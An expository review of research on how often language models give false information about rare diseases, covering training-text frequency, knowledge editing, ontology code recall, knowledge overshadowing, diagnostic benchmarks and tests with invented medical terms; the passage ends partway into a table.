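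Some of this fall comes from how many correct answers a fact has. In this data, type 1 diabetes has one correct answer for "therapeutic procedure", but hypertension is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. Relations with several correct answers made up 90.4% of the long-tail group. Accuracy hardly depended on frequency for facts with one answer, and BioGPT, another biomedical model, was more than twice as accurate on those facts as on facts with several answers.

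Part of that difference comes from the scoring, which accepts only one object per question. A model that answers "stroke" when the triple contains "heart disease" gets no credit, even though its answer is true. Accuracy on facts with several correct answers rose with frequency, but that could happen if a model has learned all the answers and tends to give the best-documented one.

Some of the counts also look unreliable. Yi and colleagues contrast type 1 diabetes, which has 106,138 papers, with Evans syndrome, which has about 23. That is implausibly few for a blood disorder known since 1951, so the software probably misses some mentions.

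The study's main question was whether knowledge editing can fill the gaps. Editing inserts a single fact into a trained model without retraining it. ROME, the most effective of the five methods, locates the layer where the model seems to store a fact and rewrites part of it. IKE leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt with some examples. For long-tail facts, the methods scored as follows:

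| Method | Gives the inserted fact | Answers a reworded question | Leaves unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 68.4% | 83.7% |
| MEND | 91.3% | 46.8% | 89.6% |
| MEMIT | 86.2% | 47.4% | 98.1% |
| IKE | 83.9% | 43.7% | 97.8% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 32.5% | 40.4% | 96.8% |

After editing with ROME, a model nearly always completed the sentence it had been taught, but it failed almost a third of the time when the question was reworded. ROME also altered about one in six unrelated answers, which would be a serious fault in a medical tool. Editing narrowed the accuracy gap between popular and obscure facts but did not close it. BioMedLM was still 16.2% less accurate, in relative terms, on obscure facts than on popular ones after editing.

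All six models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the four with the most detailed results have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Current chatbots are much larger, so these percentages are a poor guide to their failure rates.

### Codes that a model can only memorise

Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) codes follow almost no pattern. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked two models for the codes of 18,988 HPO terms. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama 3.1 405B got 9.3%. On average, a term appears nearly 31,000 times in PubMed Central, a free archive of full papers, but its code appears only about once.

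Curators annotate each disease with HPO terms for the signs it causes. They had never used 40.4% of the terms, and only 0.3% of the codes the models gave for these terms were correct. Hier and colleagues fitted a regression with nine features of each term and its code. The best predictors of a correct answer were having more disease annotations and a code that starts with three zeros, and the best predictor of an error was having no annotations. The number of times the code appears in PubMed Central also helped, but it overlaps with the annotation count. The length of the term and its place in the hierarchy made little difference.

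One suggested reason the zeros matter is that the software that divides text into tokens splits these codes into predictable chunks. Low numbers also probably belong to the terms added to the vocabulary first, so people have had longer to copy them into other documents.

A false code looks as valid as a true one because models easily learn the format but have difficulty learning which digits go with which term. Every code is "HP:" followed by seven digits. This format allows ten million codes, of which about 19,000 are in use. The digits give no hint of the meaning, so a wrong digit is harder to notice than a misspelt word. For example, seizure is HP:0001250 and ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251. A model that gets the last digit wrong can record a patient's seizures as ataxia. Checking that the code exists would not catch this mistake, because both codes are real.

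The prompt required the models to return only a code in the correct format, with no option to abstain. The study therefore measures how many codes the models had memorised, not how often they would offer a false one unprompted.

In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 recalled labels much better when they carried meaning. *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2024) reports 8% accuracy on HPO codes but 95% when the model had to turn a protein's name into its gene symbol. Most gene symbols are abbreviations, such as HGD, and GPT-4's accuracy on them did not depend on how often they appeared in PubMed Central. But the test covered only about 4,000 of the best-annotated human proteins, and even symbols in the rarest groups appeared more than 100 times each on average. The test therefore doesn't show how accurate GPT-4 is on genes that hardly anyone has studied.

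### When the common answer takes over

A model can give a wrong answer even when the right one was in its training text. Each training passage adjusts the model's weights slightly, so a common association gets far more adjustments than a rare one. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how this leads to generic answers. When a model has learned a specific fact only weakly, predicting whatever usually follows similar words lowers its average error.

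Researchers call one form of this "knowledge overshadowing". It arises when two facts share most of their wording and differ in one detail. Suppose training text often links "inherited disorder of tyrosine breakdown" with tyrosinaemia type I and its gene, FAH, and only occasionally with alkaptonuria and HGD. The shared words then make the model more likely to answer FAH, even if the question names alkaptonuria. That would explain the false gene in the invented example at the start.

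*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by training five small models on pairs of facts in unequal proportions. Hallucination increased with the imbalance on every task, and larger models did worse. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) found that the hallucination rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the more common fact and the less common one, so going from 10:1 to 100:1 adds about as much hallucination as going from 100:1 to 1,000:1. The rate also rises with the logarithms of the model's size and the relative length of the two facts. If the length effect carries over to medicine, a long case history with one unusual clue is a risky question.

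Something similar happens in genetics. *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization* asked models to list the genes most likely to explain a patient's signs. GPT-4 put FOXG1 in its top ten in 22.1% of the experiments, although it was not the correct gene for any patient. DHX30, which was often the correct gene, never reached the top 50 for any model. With one of the prompts, GPT-4 failed to propose 88 of the 165 genes that were correct for at least one patient. FOXG1 is an understandable suggestion because faults in it cause severe developmental delay and seizures, which are common to many genetic disorders. But a model that suggests it so often is probably relying more on how often the gene appears in the literature than on the patient's signs. *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models* also found that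 models favour genes that researchers have studied or reported more often.

### Few sources and several names

*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes an effort to collect as much text on rare diseases as possible. Textbooks, guidelines and encyclopaedias yielded 35,722 entries in several languages on 6,820 diseases, about five per disease, and PubMed Central added 30,101 case reports. With so few sources, a model can mistake a coincidence for a feature of the disease. If two of the six known patients with a disorder also happened to have asthma, the model has little other text showing that the asthma was unrelated. When two reports disagree, there may be no larger study to settle the question.

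Training text also contains plainly unsupported claims. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examined disputed medical claims in public training collections. In one collection, Dolma, 61% of the relevant documents supported a link between fluoride and cancer, and 52% supported Gerson therapy, a diet-based regime, as a cancer treatment. Both subjects are well known and have plenty of reliable text written about them. If a disease has only a dozen web pages, one clinic selling an unproven treatment could account for a large share of what a model learns about treating it.

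When a disease has more than one name, this small body of text is divided further. Granulomatosis with polyangiitis was called Wegener's granulomatosis until about 2011, so older papers use one name and newer ones the other. A model has to learn that the two are the same disease before it can combine what it has learned under each. Many documents give both names for a well-known disease, but hardly any may do so for an obscure one. DHX30 was formerly called DDX30, which may be part of the reason the models missed it. Kim and colleagues add that clinical terms differ between regions. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025) reports that rare-disease names are often ambiguous, which makes expert labelling inconsistent.

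Rare names also tend to break into more tokens than common words, and Badhe and colleagues argue that this makes them harder to learn. A real but barely documented name may even be hard for a model to distinguish from an invented one.

Outdated information also lasts longer where little is published. When a drug for a common disease is approved, thousands of new pages mention it within months. For some time after nitisinone was approved for alkaptonuria, pages saying that no treatment exists probably still outnumbered pages mentioning the drug.

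### What larger models have changed

Larger models recall more obscure facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for how well it matched a real publication and whether it was relevant. None of this was a medical test, but invented references are a common medical hallucination. For 16 models with known sizes, the best-fitting formula was

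$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. By this formula, making a model ten times larger compensates for a topic having about 1,600 times less literature. The references that models got right fit this picture: half of those from Llama 3.1 8B had more than 2,419 citations, while for the 405B version the midpoint was 806.

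But even the best model did badly on the most obscure topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Asking for ten references when only 32 works exist is a hard test. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need to be about 30 times larger to score 0.90 on the second topic, though their printed formula gives closer to 20 times. One of them co-founded the service that checked the references, so the other four validated it without using his ratings.

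Kandpal and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2023. Their trend line implied that a model like BLOOM would need a quintillion parameters to match people on rare questions, although they give the figure as a quadrillion, a thousand times fewer, in their introduction. Both figures depend on developers training models as they did in 2022, but developers have since changed their methods.

The overshadowing papers measured whether a common fact overrides a rare one that the model has also seen, and found that larger models hallucinate more in this way. This may not conflict with the findings above, because a larger model could know more rare facts and still be more likely to give the common answer when a question resembles a common one. The 2024 experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they cannot show whether this happens in current models.

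### Errors that frequency does not explain

In the study of references, model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in scores. Scores for models of the same size differed by up to 0.23 depending on how their developers had trained them.

The information in a patient's record can matter as much as the amount published about the disease. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the unpublished admission records of 158 patients with nine rare blood diseases. All the models did poorly on four of the diseases, which had fewer PubMed papers than most of the others. But acquired haemophilia also had few papers, and the models did especially well on it. The records of patients with the four difficult diseases contained fewer diagnostic keywords, which suggests that a distinctive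 finding can compensate for a lack of published papers. With only nine diseases, the study could not separate the effect of keywords from that of publication volume.

A model also doesn't need much text in the language of the question. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* turned 4,917 coded cases into descriptions in ten languages and found similar performance across them. Text frequency alone would predict worse diagnoses in languages other than English, because models train mostly on English. Knowledge learned in English evidently carries over, at least among those ten languages.

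Researchers disagree about whether rarity itself makes models less accurate. RareArena, a benchmark built from published case reports, found no decline in accuracy as diseases became rarer, and linked accuracy to the number of PubMed mentions instead. Jiang and colleagues did find a decline, and tried to control for how much text exists about each disease by comparing diseases with similar numbers of records in their collection. With each disease weighted equally, the gap in accuracy between less rare and ultra-rare diseases (which they define as affecting fewer than ten people per million) barely changed, from 15.9 to 15.1 percentage points. But the number of records is a poor measure of how much text exists, especially since a single contributor's account supplied 98.7% of them. A second comparison used only 13 pairs of diseases.

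Jiang and colleagues also argue that the models fail to use the patient's findings, which were in the prompt. A simple program that matches such findings against stored disease profiles did far better than the small language models. The comparison is not quite fair, because the program can look up every profile, while a language model has to recall it from its weights. A model that has never learned which signs a disease causes cannot use them to identify the disease, however clearly the prompt lists them.

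## How often are models wrong about real rare diseases?

There is no reliable figure for how often language models hallucinate about rare diseases, because most researchers who test models on these diseases measure something else. Many describe a patient and check whether the model names the right disease. This measures diagnostic accuracy, but a model can get a diagnosis wrong without inventing any facts. Other researchers name a disease, ask for its genes and signs, and compare the reply with a database. This shows how much a model can recall, but a claim missing from the database may still be true. A few teams have had people check answers for invented details, which counts hallucinations directly, but they did not choose their cases for rarity.

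### What six models know about 10,892 diseases

Groza, Marcello and colleagues ran the broadest test of recall in *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases* (2025). They gave six general-purpose models the name and synonyms of every disease in Orphanet and asked for its core signs and the genes that cause it. Their Orphanet export had 10,892 entries, a number this high probably because it included subtypes and broad categories. Two of the models were commercial, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other four were open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

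The models replied in ordinary words, so software had to match each sign to an HPO term. Three small language models then voted on every match, and the researchers kept only the unanimous ones. They compared the resulting list *A* with the reference list *B* by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared terms by the number of terms in either list:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

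If Orphanet lists 15 signs for a disease (its median number) and a model also lists 15, with three signs on both lists, the index is 3/27, or 0.11. The median index was below 0.10 for all six models. Counting only the signs that Orphanet marks as frequent raised the median to just 0.11 for Claude and 0.09 for GPT-4o.

The Jaccard index gives no credit for close but inexact terms, such as "intellectual disability" where the reference has "severe intellectual disability". On a second measure, which gives partial credit for related terms, the commercial models scored about 0.55 out of 1 and the open models about 0.40. Neither measure separates omissions from false statements. A model that listed only three of the 15 signs, with no false ones, would have a Jaccard index of 0.2.

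The models did better on genes. One likely reason is that a gene has one standard symbol, while doctors describe the same sign in many ways. Claude's median recall, the share of the listed genes that it named, was 0.64, and GPT-4o's was 0.61. The open models ranged from 0.35 to 0.50. For a disease with a single gene, recall can only be 0 or 1, so these medians are hard to interpret for individual diseases. Precision, the share of the genes a model named that were on the list, was lower than recall for every model, because the models added many genes that the databases do not link to the disease.

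### A sign missing from the database may still be real

Groza and colleagues manually checked 130 of the signs that GPT-4o or Claude gave for a genetic disease when Orphanet listed nothing for that disease in the same part of the body. They chose from this group because they thought it was the most likely to contain hallucinations. Published reports supported 42.3% of the signs, and another 27.0% were already in OMIM, a catalogue of inherited diseases and their genes. The remaining 30.7% were invalid, though some of these were indirect effects of the disease, such as respiratory distress in COFS syndrome, a severe developmental disorder.

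One of the supported signs was nephronophthisis, a kidney disease, in people with cranioectodermal dysplasia, which mainly affects the skeleton, skin and teeth. Neither Orphanet nor OMIM listed this link. A grader who treated every unlisted sign as a hallucination would have been wrong about more than two-thirds of the sample.

The reviewers' standard was lenient, however, because they accepted published case reports, and a single report can record a coincidence. The sample also left out every sign that Orphanet lists, so the 30.7% is not a hallucination rate for the models' answers as a whole. An automated search of PubMed abstracts found much less support. For the typical disease, it found support for none of the new signs or genes, though it probably missed some true claims because abstracts omit many details.

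Groza and colleagues suggest trusting an unlisted claim more when several models produce it separately, though they acknowledge that models trained on similar text can share mistakes. In one case, they found published support for a link between the gene FOXG1 and atypical Rett syndrome that neither Orphanet nor OMIM listed. But GPT-4 also kept proposing FOXG1 in the earlier gene-ranking experiments, where it was never the right answer, so if two models both overuse the gene, their agreement on it is weak evidence.

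Groza and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a disease's prevalence and how closely a model's list of signs matched Orphanet's. Leydig-cell hypoplasia, an ultra-rare disorder of male sexual development, scored about as well as tuberous sclerosis, which is far more common. They take this as evidence against the idea that models merely reflect how often a subject appears on the web. But they compared the scores with the number of patients, not the amount of text, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that accuracy rises with the number of documents.

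### Naming the disease from a patient's findings

A model can recall a disease's signs and still fail to recognise the disease in a patient. Groza and colleagues loaded each model's lists of signs into LIRICAL, a program that ranks diseases by how well a patient's findings fit their stored profiles. With Claude's lists, the program found the right disease about as often as it did with Orphanet's. But when the researchers asked the models to diagnose the same patients (about 8,000) directly, the share of cases with the right disease among the first ten suggestions rarely exceeded 10%.

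Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, compared seven models with Exomiser, a program that diagnostic laboratories use. Their 5,213 cases came from 726 publications and covered 378 genetic diseases. Each prompt gave the patient's sex, age and findings, including findings that doctors had looked for but not seen. The cases had an average of 16 Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) terms each. Exomiser normally also analyses the patient's genome, but here it received only the findings.

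| Right disease ranked | Exomiser | o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| In the top three | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| In the top ten | 58.5% | 36.8% |

OpenAI's o1-preview was the best of the seven. The best of the three medical models, Meditron3-70B, ranked the right disease first in 19% of cases, while MedFound-176B did so in 0.1%. Several of the researchers belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser, but they scored the answers by a fixed rule rather than their own judgement. Software matched each suggested diagnosis to an entry in Mondo, a standard catalogue of diseases, and accepted a disease family in place of the exact subtype. For example, "geleophysic dysplasia" counted as correct for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2, because the subtypes look alike without a genetic test.

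In earlier work, two people scored a model's answers to 80 published hospital cases and agreed on only 66% of the scores, which shows why such a rule is needed. The rule may also help explain why Groza and colleagues found much lower accuracy with cases from the same collection. They counted answers that named a broader disease category separately from exact matches, and accepting those answers improved every model's results.

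About 95% of the diagnoses the models suggested matched an entry in Mondo, so the models seldom made up a disease, even though the best model's first choice was wrong in about three-quarters of cases. But the matching software accepted close matches too, so it could have paired an invented name with a similar real one. No one checked the models' statements about those diseases, so the study gives no hallucination rate.

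### Patients with more than a hundred findings

Published case reports are tidier than hospital records because their writers choose the findings that matter. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on records from MIMIC-IV, a large set of anonymised data from an American hospital. They sampled 1,000 patients and used software to search the notes for rare diseases. The software flagged 223 patients, and at least three of four medical students confirmed a rare disease in 145 of them. Those 145 patients had 192 rare-disease diagnoses in total and an average of 128 findings each, eight times as many as in the cases Reese and colleagues used.

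Five open models received the findings and had to list the ten most likely rare diseases. Llama 3.3 70B did best, ranking 20.3% of the 192 diagnoses first and 40.1% in its top ten. Because some patients had more than one rare disease, a model could rank at most 145 of the 192 diagnoses (75.5%) first.

The models often failed even when the patient had at least one finding that Orphanet lists for the disease. They did better when the patient's findings overlapped heavily with Orphanet's list. The task may have been unfair in some cases, because someone with a long-standing rare disease can be in hospital for an unrelated reason, and many of the 128 findings would then concern that other problem. Eiz AlDin and colleagues tested no commercial models, so the results don't show how the best chatbots of the time would have done.

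### Fifteen studies in one average

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 recall@1 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. The pooled recall@1 was 43.3% (95% confidence interval 35.1 to 51.6%). The results from Reese and colleagues and from *MIMIC-RD* are among the 19, so the pooled figure does not independently confirm them.

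The range to expect from a new test is much wider than the confidence interval, which describes only the uncertainty in the average. The individual results ran from 19.3% to 82.0%, and the I² statistic was 99.6%, which means that nearly all of this variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. When results vary this much, the pooling method gives them all similar weight, so a test on 45 patients with skeletal disorders counted almost as much as the 5,213 cases of Reese and colleagues. Eight of the 19 results came from systems with additions such as retrieval, fine-tuning or an agent design like DeepRare's. Models without these additions had a pooled recall@1 of 35.4%, which is the better figure for an ordinary chatbot without a search tool.

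All 19 results had a high risk of bias. Under the review's rules, a high rating in any one of seven areas was enough for a high rating overall. The most common problem, in 18 of the 19, was that the model might have seen the test cases or their diagnoses during training. Such exposure would make a model look better at diagnosis than it is. One fine-tuned model in the review got 47.6% of cases right when the disease had appeared in its fine-tuning data and 7.0% when it had not. None of the studies tested a model on new patients as they arrived.

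Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy varied more between benchmarks than between types of system. Pooled recall@1 was 52.0% on RareBench, which collects cases from several public sources, and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, which Reese and colleagues used. By Orphanet's prevalence figures, 29.3% of the diseases in RareBench and 52.8% of those in the Phenopacket Store are ultra-rare. Across the benchmarks, the accuracy of models working alone fell by 5.8 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of ultra-rare diseases.

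This is weak evidence that ultra-rare diseases are harder for models. Nguyen and colleagues planned to compare types of system and types of input. They turned to the benchmarks only after those comparisons failed to explain the variation, and they call the analysis exploratory. The Phenopacket Store figure comes from two results, based on overlapping sets of 5,213 and 4,917 cases. Both results came from models working alone, whereas two of the six RareBench results came from systems with additions. This difference in systems explains only part of the gap, because the other four RareBench results still range from 32.3% to 55.0%. The researchers could also match only 49.1% of the Phenopacket Store's diseases to Orphanet, so the true share of ultra-rare diseases in it could be quite different.

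A third benchmark, MAC Medline, doesn't fit the pattern. About 30% of its diseases are ultra-rare, almost the same as in RareBench, yet models working alone ranked the right disease first in only 16 to 20% of its cases, compared with 32 to 46% in RareBench. MAC Medline consists of case reports published after 2022, nearly all of different diseases. The study that used it was the only one Nguyen and colleagues rated at low risk of having test cases in the training data. Older benchmarks may therefore seem easier partly because their cases were in the models' training data. RareBench also has several patients for many of its diseases, so a model that diagnoses a few of those diseases well can score highly.

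### Counting invented details

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, counted hallucinations. They took 67 difficult cases from printed Chinese casebooks, excluding any they could find online. All the patients had mainly digestive symptoms, but many turned out to have blood, immune or genetic diseases. The researchers translated the cases into English and asked seven models for several possible diagnoses and the most likely one. They ran every case four times on each model, which gave 1,876 responses.

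Two pairs of doctors compared each response with the patient's record. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any fabricated information about the patient, such as a symptom, test or medicine that was not in the record. By this standard, 685 responses (36.5%) contained a hallucination, with rates ranging from 21.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two pairs agreed closely, so these figures are unlikely to depend much on who did the counting. The doctors counted responses rather than individual fabrications, so a response with one invented symptom counted the same as one with five.

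The invented details often supported the model's diagnosis. In a hypothetical case, a model that suspects coeliac disease might write that the patient's antibody test was positive when the record mentions no such test. If the diagnosis were still right, the doctor would have false evidence for it, but the case would count as correct in a measure of diagnostic accuracy.

Yang and colleagues found that rounds with more hallucinations tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.458 across 28 rounds (four for each of seven models). Each model's four rounds were very similar, so this is closer to a comparison of seven models than of 28 separate tests. The relationship was also loose, since Gemini 1.5 Pro hallucinated most often but was right in 24.6% of its responses, compared with 6.0% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

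Within a single model's responses, invented details and wrong diagnoses were almost unrelated. The phi coefficient, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no facts go together, was between 0 and 0.128 for every model, where 1 would be a perfect match. Better models invent less overall, but the absence of invented details in an answer is only weak evidence that its diagnosis is right.

Two doctors also looked for the cause of each diagnostic error. They blamed missing knowledge for none of the errors by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3 Opus and for 4.2% of those by GPT-4o. They attributed most of the models' errors to ignoring or misreading an important clue. Five of the gastroenterologists in the study blamed missing knowledge for 64.3% of their own errors. If these judgements are right, a shortage of training text was not the main cause of the models' errors. But the doctors could judge only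 from the models' written answers, and a model that has weakly learned what a clue means may appear to have ignored it.

### How often ordinary medical answers contain errors

The 36.5% rate on difficult cases needs a baseline, because models also make errors about well-documented subjects. Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) provide a rough one in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*. They had Llama 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, write questions and answers based on paragraphs from medical textbooks. Medically trained annotators checked the results against the paragraphs and found hallucinations in 1,090 of 5,543 items (19.7%), even though the model had been given the source text.

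Colelough and colleagues define hallucination broadly, to include content that is inaccurate, irrelevant or unfaithful to the instructions. The number of hallucinated items is close to the 1,102 flags that annotators raised, of which the paper lists 641 as comments only. Some of the 19.7% may therefore reflect complaints about wording or a badly designed question. The paper reports that 98.8% of the items received the top mark for plausibility, but annotators were rating each item's relevance to general medical practice, so this mark doesn't directly measure how convincing the false answers were.

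In a second experiment, models answered the finished questions. The hallucination rate fell from 27.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 9.3% for one with 70 billion. None of the six models named in this experiment has only 1 billion parameters, so the source of the 27.1% figure is unclear. Questions phrased negatively, such as which drug is *not* safe, produced 6 to 9% more hallucinations than the same questions phrased positively.

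The textbook rate and the rate for difficult digestive cases come from different tasks, models and definitions, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to rarity. The textbook rate mainly shows that an open model of this kind also made frequent errors on standard material. A study that tests only rare diseases and finds a high hallucination rate therefore does not show that rarity caused it.

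Definitions matter just as much when the item is a reference to a paper. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, two raters checked 300 references that GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 had supplied on the intensive care of patients with brain injury and stroke. The hallucination rate could be reported as 55.0%, the share of references with some inaccuracy, or as 28.3%, the share that did not exist.

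### Newer models, and the comparison that is missing

Most of these figures are for models released in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones diagnose better. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests both how models work through a case and their final diagnosis. GPT-4.1 gave the right diagnosis in 74.2% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 87.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 90.7%. These scores are not broken down into rare and common diseases, and they are not hallucination rates.

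*Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on choosing which specialist a patient should see first. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 71.4% correct. In the one set of cases that people also attempted, the models averaged 59.8% and registered nurses 49.1%. Choosing a specialty is easier than naming the disease, because there were only 30 specialties and a case could have several acceptable answers.

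The closest thing to a comparison of rare and common subjects with recent models is a test of medical coding. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to give SNOMED CT codes for the medical terms in hospital discharge summaries. Without retrieval, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the models' codes did not exist. The researchers also compared how often each concept appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries with the share of non-existent codes the models gave for it. This share was higher for rarer concepts, but the correlation was only −0.0386, so frequency explained about 0.15% of the variation.

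This is weak evidence that rarity makes no difference to hallucination. The comparison covered only codes that do not exist, and most of the models' mistakes were real codes for the wrong concept. When Born and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 exactly which words to code, 45.3% of its codes were right and 13.6% did not exist, which leaves about 41% that were real but wrong. Those errors could depend much more on rarity. Frequency in hospital notes is also only a rough guide to frequency in training text. And the correlation measures a straight-line relationship, so a few extremely common concepts can hide a difference among the rest. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, but that would give them a reason to make the models' overall error rate look high, not to hide an effect of rarity.

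No published study appears to have used matched questions to compare hallucination on rare and common diseases. In such a study, researchers could, for example, ask a model for the usual treatment, main complications and first-line test for both asthma and alkaptonuria, with the same wording and the same option to abstain. Doctors unaware of the study's purpose would then check every claim against the same kinds of source. Groza and colleagues used one prompt for every disease, but all the diseases were rare, and the scores did not separate missing facts from false ones.

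Error rates are hard to measure for many rare conditions, partly because nobody has written down the correct answers. Jung and Gonen give this as a reason for testing models on invented concepts, where any description is false. They found that models behave much the same way with invented concepts as with rare ones, so invented concepts are a useful substitute, but tests on them don't give an error rate for real diseases.

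### The figures side by side

| Source | Models | Task | Denominator | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groza and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; GPT-4o | Name a rare disease's genes | Genes in Orphanet and OMIM | Listed genes that the model named (median) | 64%; 61% |
| Groza and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o | List a rare disease's signs | 130 signs missing from Orphanet | Signs that reviewers judged invalid | 30.7% |
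| Reese and colleagues, 2025 | o1-preview | Diagnose from published findings | 5,213 cases | Right disease or its family ranked first | 23.6% |
| Eiz AlDin and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | Diagnose from hospital notes | 192 diagnoses in 145 patients | Right disease ranked first | 20.3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, some with additions | Diagnose rare diseases | 19 results on 39,529 cases | Right disease ranked first (pooled) | 43.3% |
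| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Diagnose difficult digestive cases | 1,876 responses | Responses with any invented detail about the patient | 36.5% (21.3–62.7% by model) |
| Colelough and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 70B Instruct | Write a question and answer from a textbook passage | 5,543 items | Items with false, unsupported or irrelevant content | 19.7% |
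| *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026 | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | Supply references | 300 references | References that do not exist; references with any inaccuracy | 28.3%; 55.0% |
| Born and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Give SNOMED CT codes without retrieval | All codes produced | Codes that do not exist | 10.9–19.3% |

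Averaging the last column would be meaningless because some rows count successes and others count errors. Converting the successes to failure rates would not help, because the 56.7% of cases in which the right disease was not ranked first are mostly diagnostic errors, and nobody counted the invented facts in them.

Even the rows that count errors use different units. If each of a model's answers contains ten claims, one of them false, its hallucination rate is 10% per claim and 100% per answer. When Born and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 which words to code, 19.3% of all the codes it produced did not exist. Counting each distinct code only once raised the figure to 52.5%, because the model repeated valid codes far more often than false ones.

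Studies also check answers against different references. Yang and colleagues compared answers with a patient's record, so a false statement about a disease in general might not have counted. Colelough and colleagues compared them with a single textbook paragraph, so a true statement that wasn't in the paragraph could count as unsupported. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, found that only five of its 21 sources directly studied hallucination or the reliability of models' output. It did not pool the numbers because the models, settings, outcomes and definitions differed too much.

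## How often do models accept diseases and findings that do not exist?

Answers about invented diseases are much easier to grade than answers about rare ones. Since any description of an invented disease is false, the grader only has to decide whether the model described it or expressed doubt. The model also can't have memorised the answers, whereas the possibility of memorisation weakened nearly all the diagnostic tests of real rare diseases.

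The drawback is that such a test shows whether a model rejects a false premise, and says little about how much medicine it knows.

### Making up medical terms by the thousand

The largest test of this kind is PHANTOMBENCH, for which Jung and Gonen generated 62,411 concepts that do not exist. About 30,000 come from three collections of medical vocabulary. The rest imitate scientific and legal terms or the names of events, places and creative works.

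Their program makes a term by replacing half of the words in a real one. The replacements are either words from other real terms or blends that join the start of one word to the end of another, such as "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule". The medical terms it produced include "hemophilia lymphoma", "urodynamic carotid stenosis" and "Convulorrhea".

The program then searches for each candidate in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion training documents, and discards any that appears there. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates.

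A phrase can describe something real even if nobody has written it before. One term that remained after the search was "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so the phrase could reasonably be taken as an unusual name for a real reaction. Such cases seem too few to affect the results much. In a sample of 2,260 concepts, a model with web search classified 4.6% as real, and 6.9% had a variant, such as a slightly different wording, that appeared in Dolma. Excluding either group changed hallucination rates by at most 1.7 percentage points.

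It is less clear how convincing a doctor would find the terms. Two fluent English speakers rated the invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones, but neither was a medical expert and their ratings barely agreed with each other.

### "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?"

Jung and Gonen asked each model whether a concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified every reply, counting it as an abstention if the tested model expressed doubt, asked for context, suggested a typing error or said it was guessing the meaning from the parts of the term. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that did none of these.

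The wording of the question made a very large difference. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newest models in the study, treated 6.3% of invented terms as real when the question was whether they existed, and 41.6% when the question was what they meant. These rates come from a subset of 1,060 terms, of which 500 are medical, 500 scientific and 60 legal, so they are not purely medical figures. Other models show the same gap on the same terms:

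| Model | Hallucination rate, "Does it exist?" | Hallucination rate, "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
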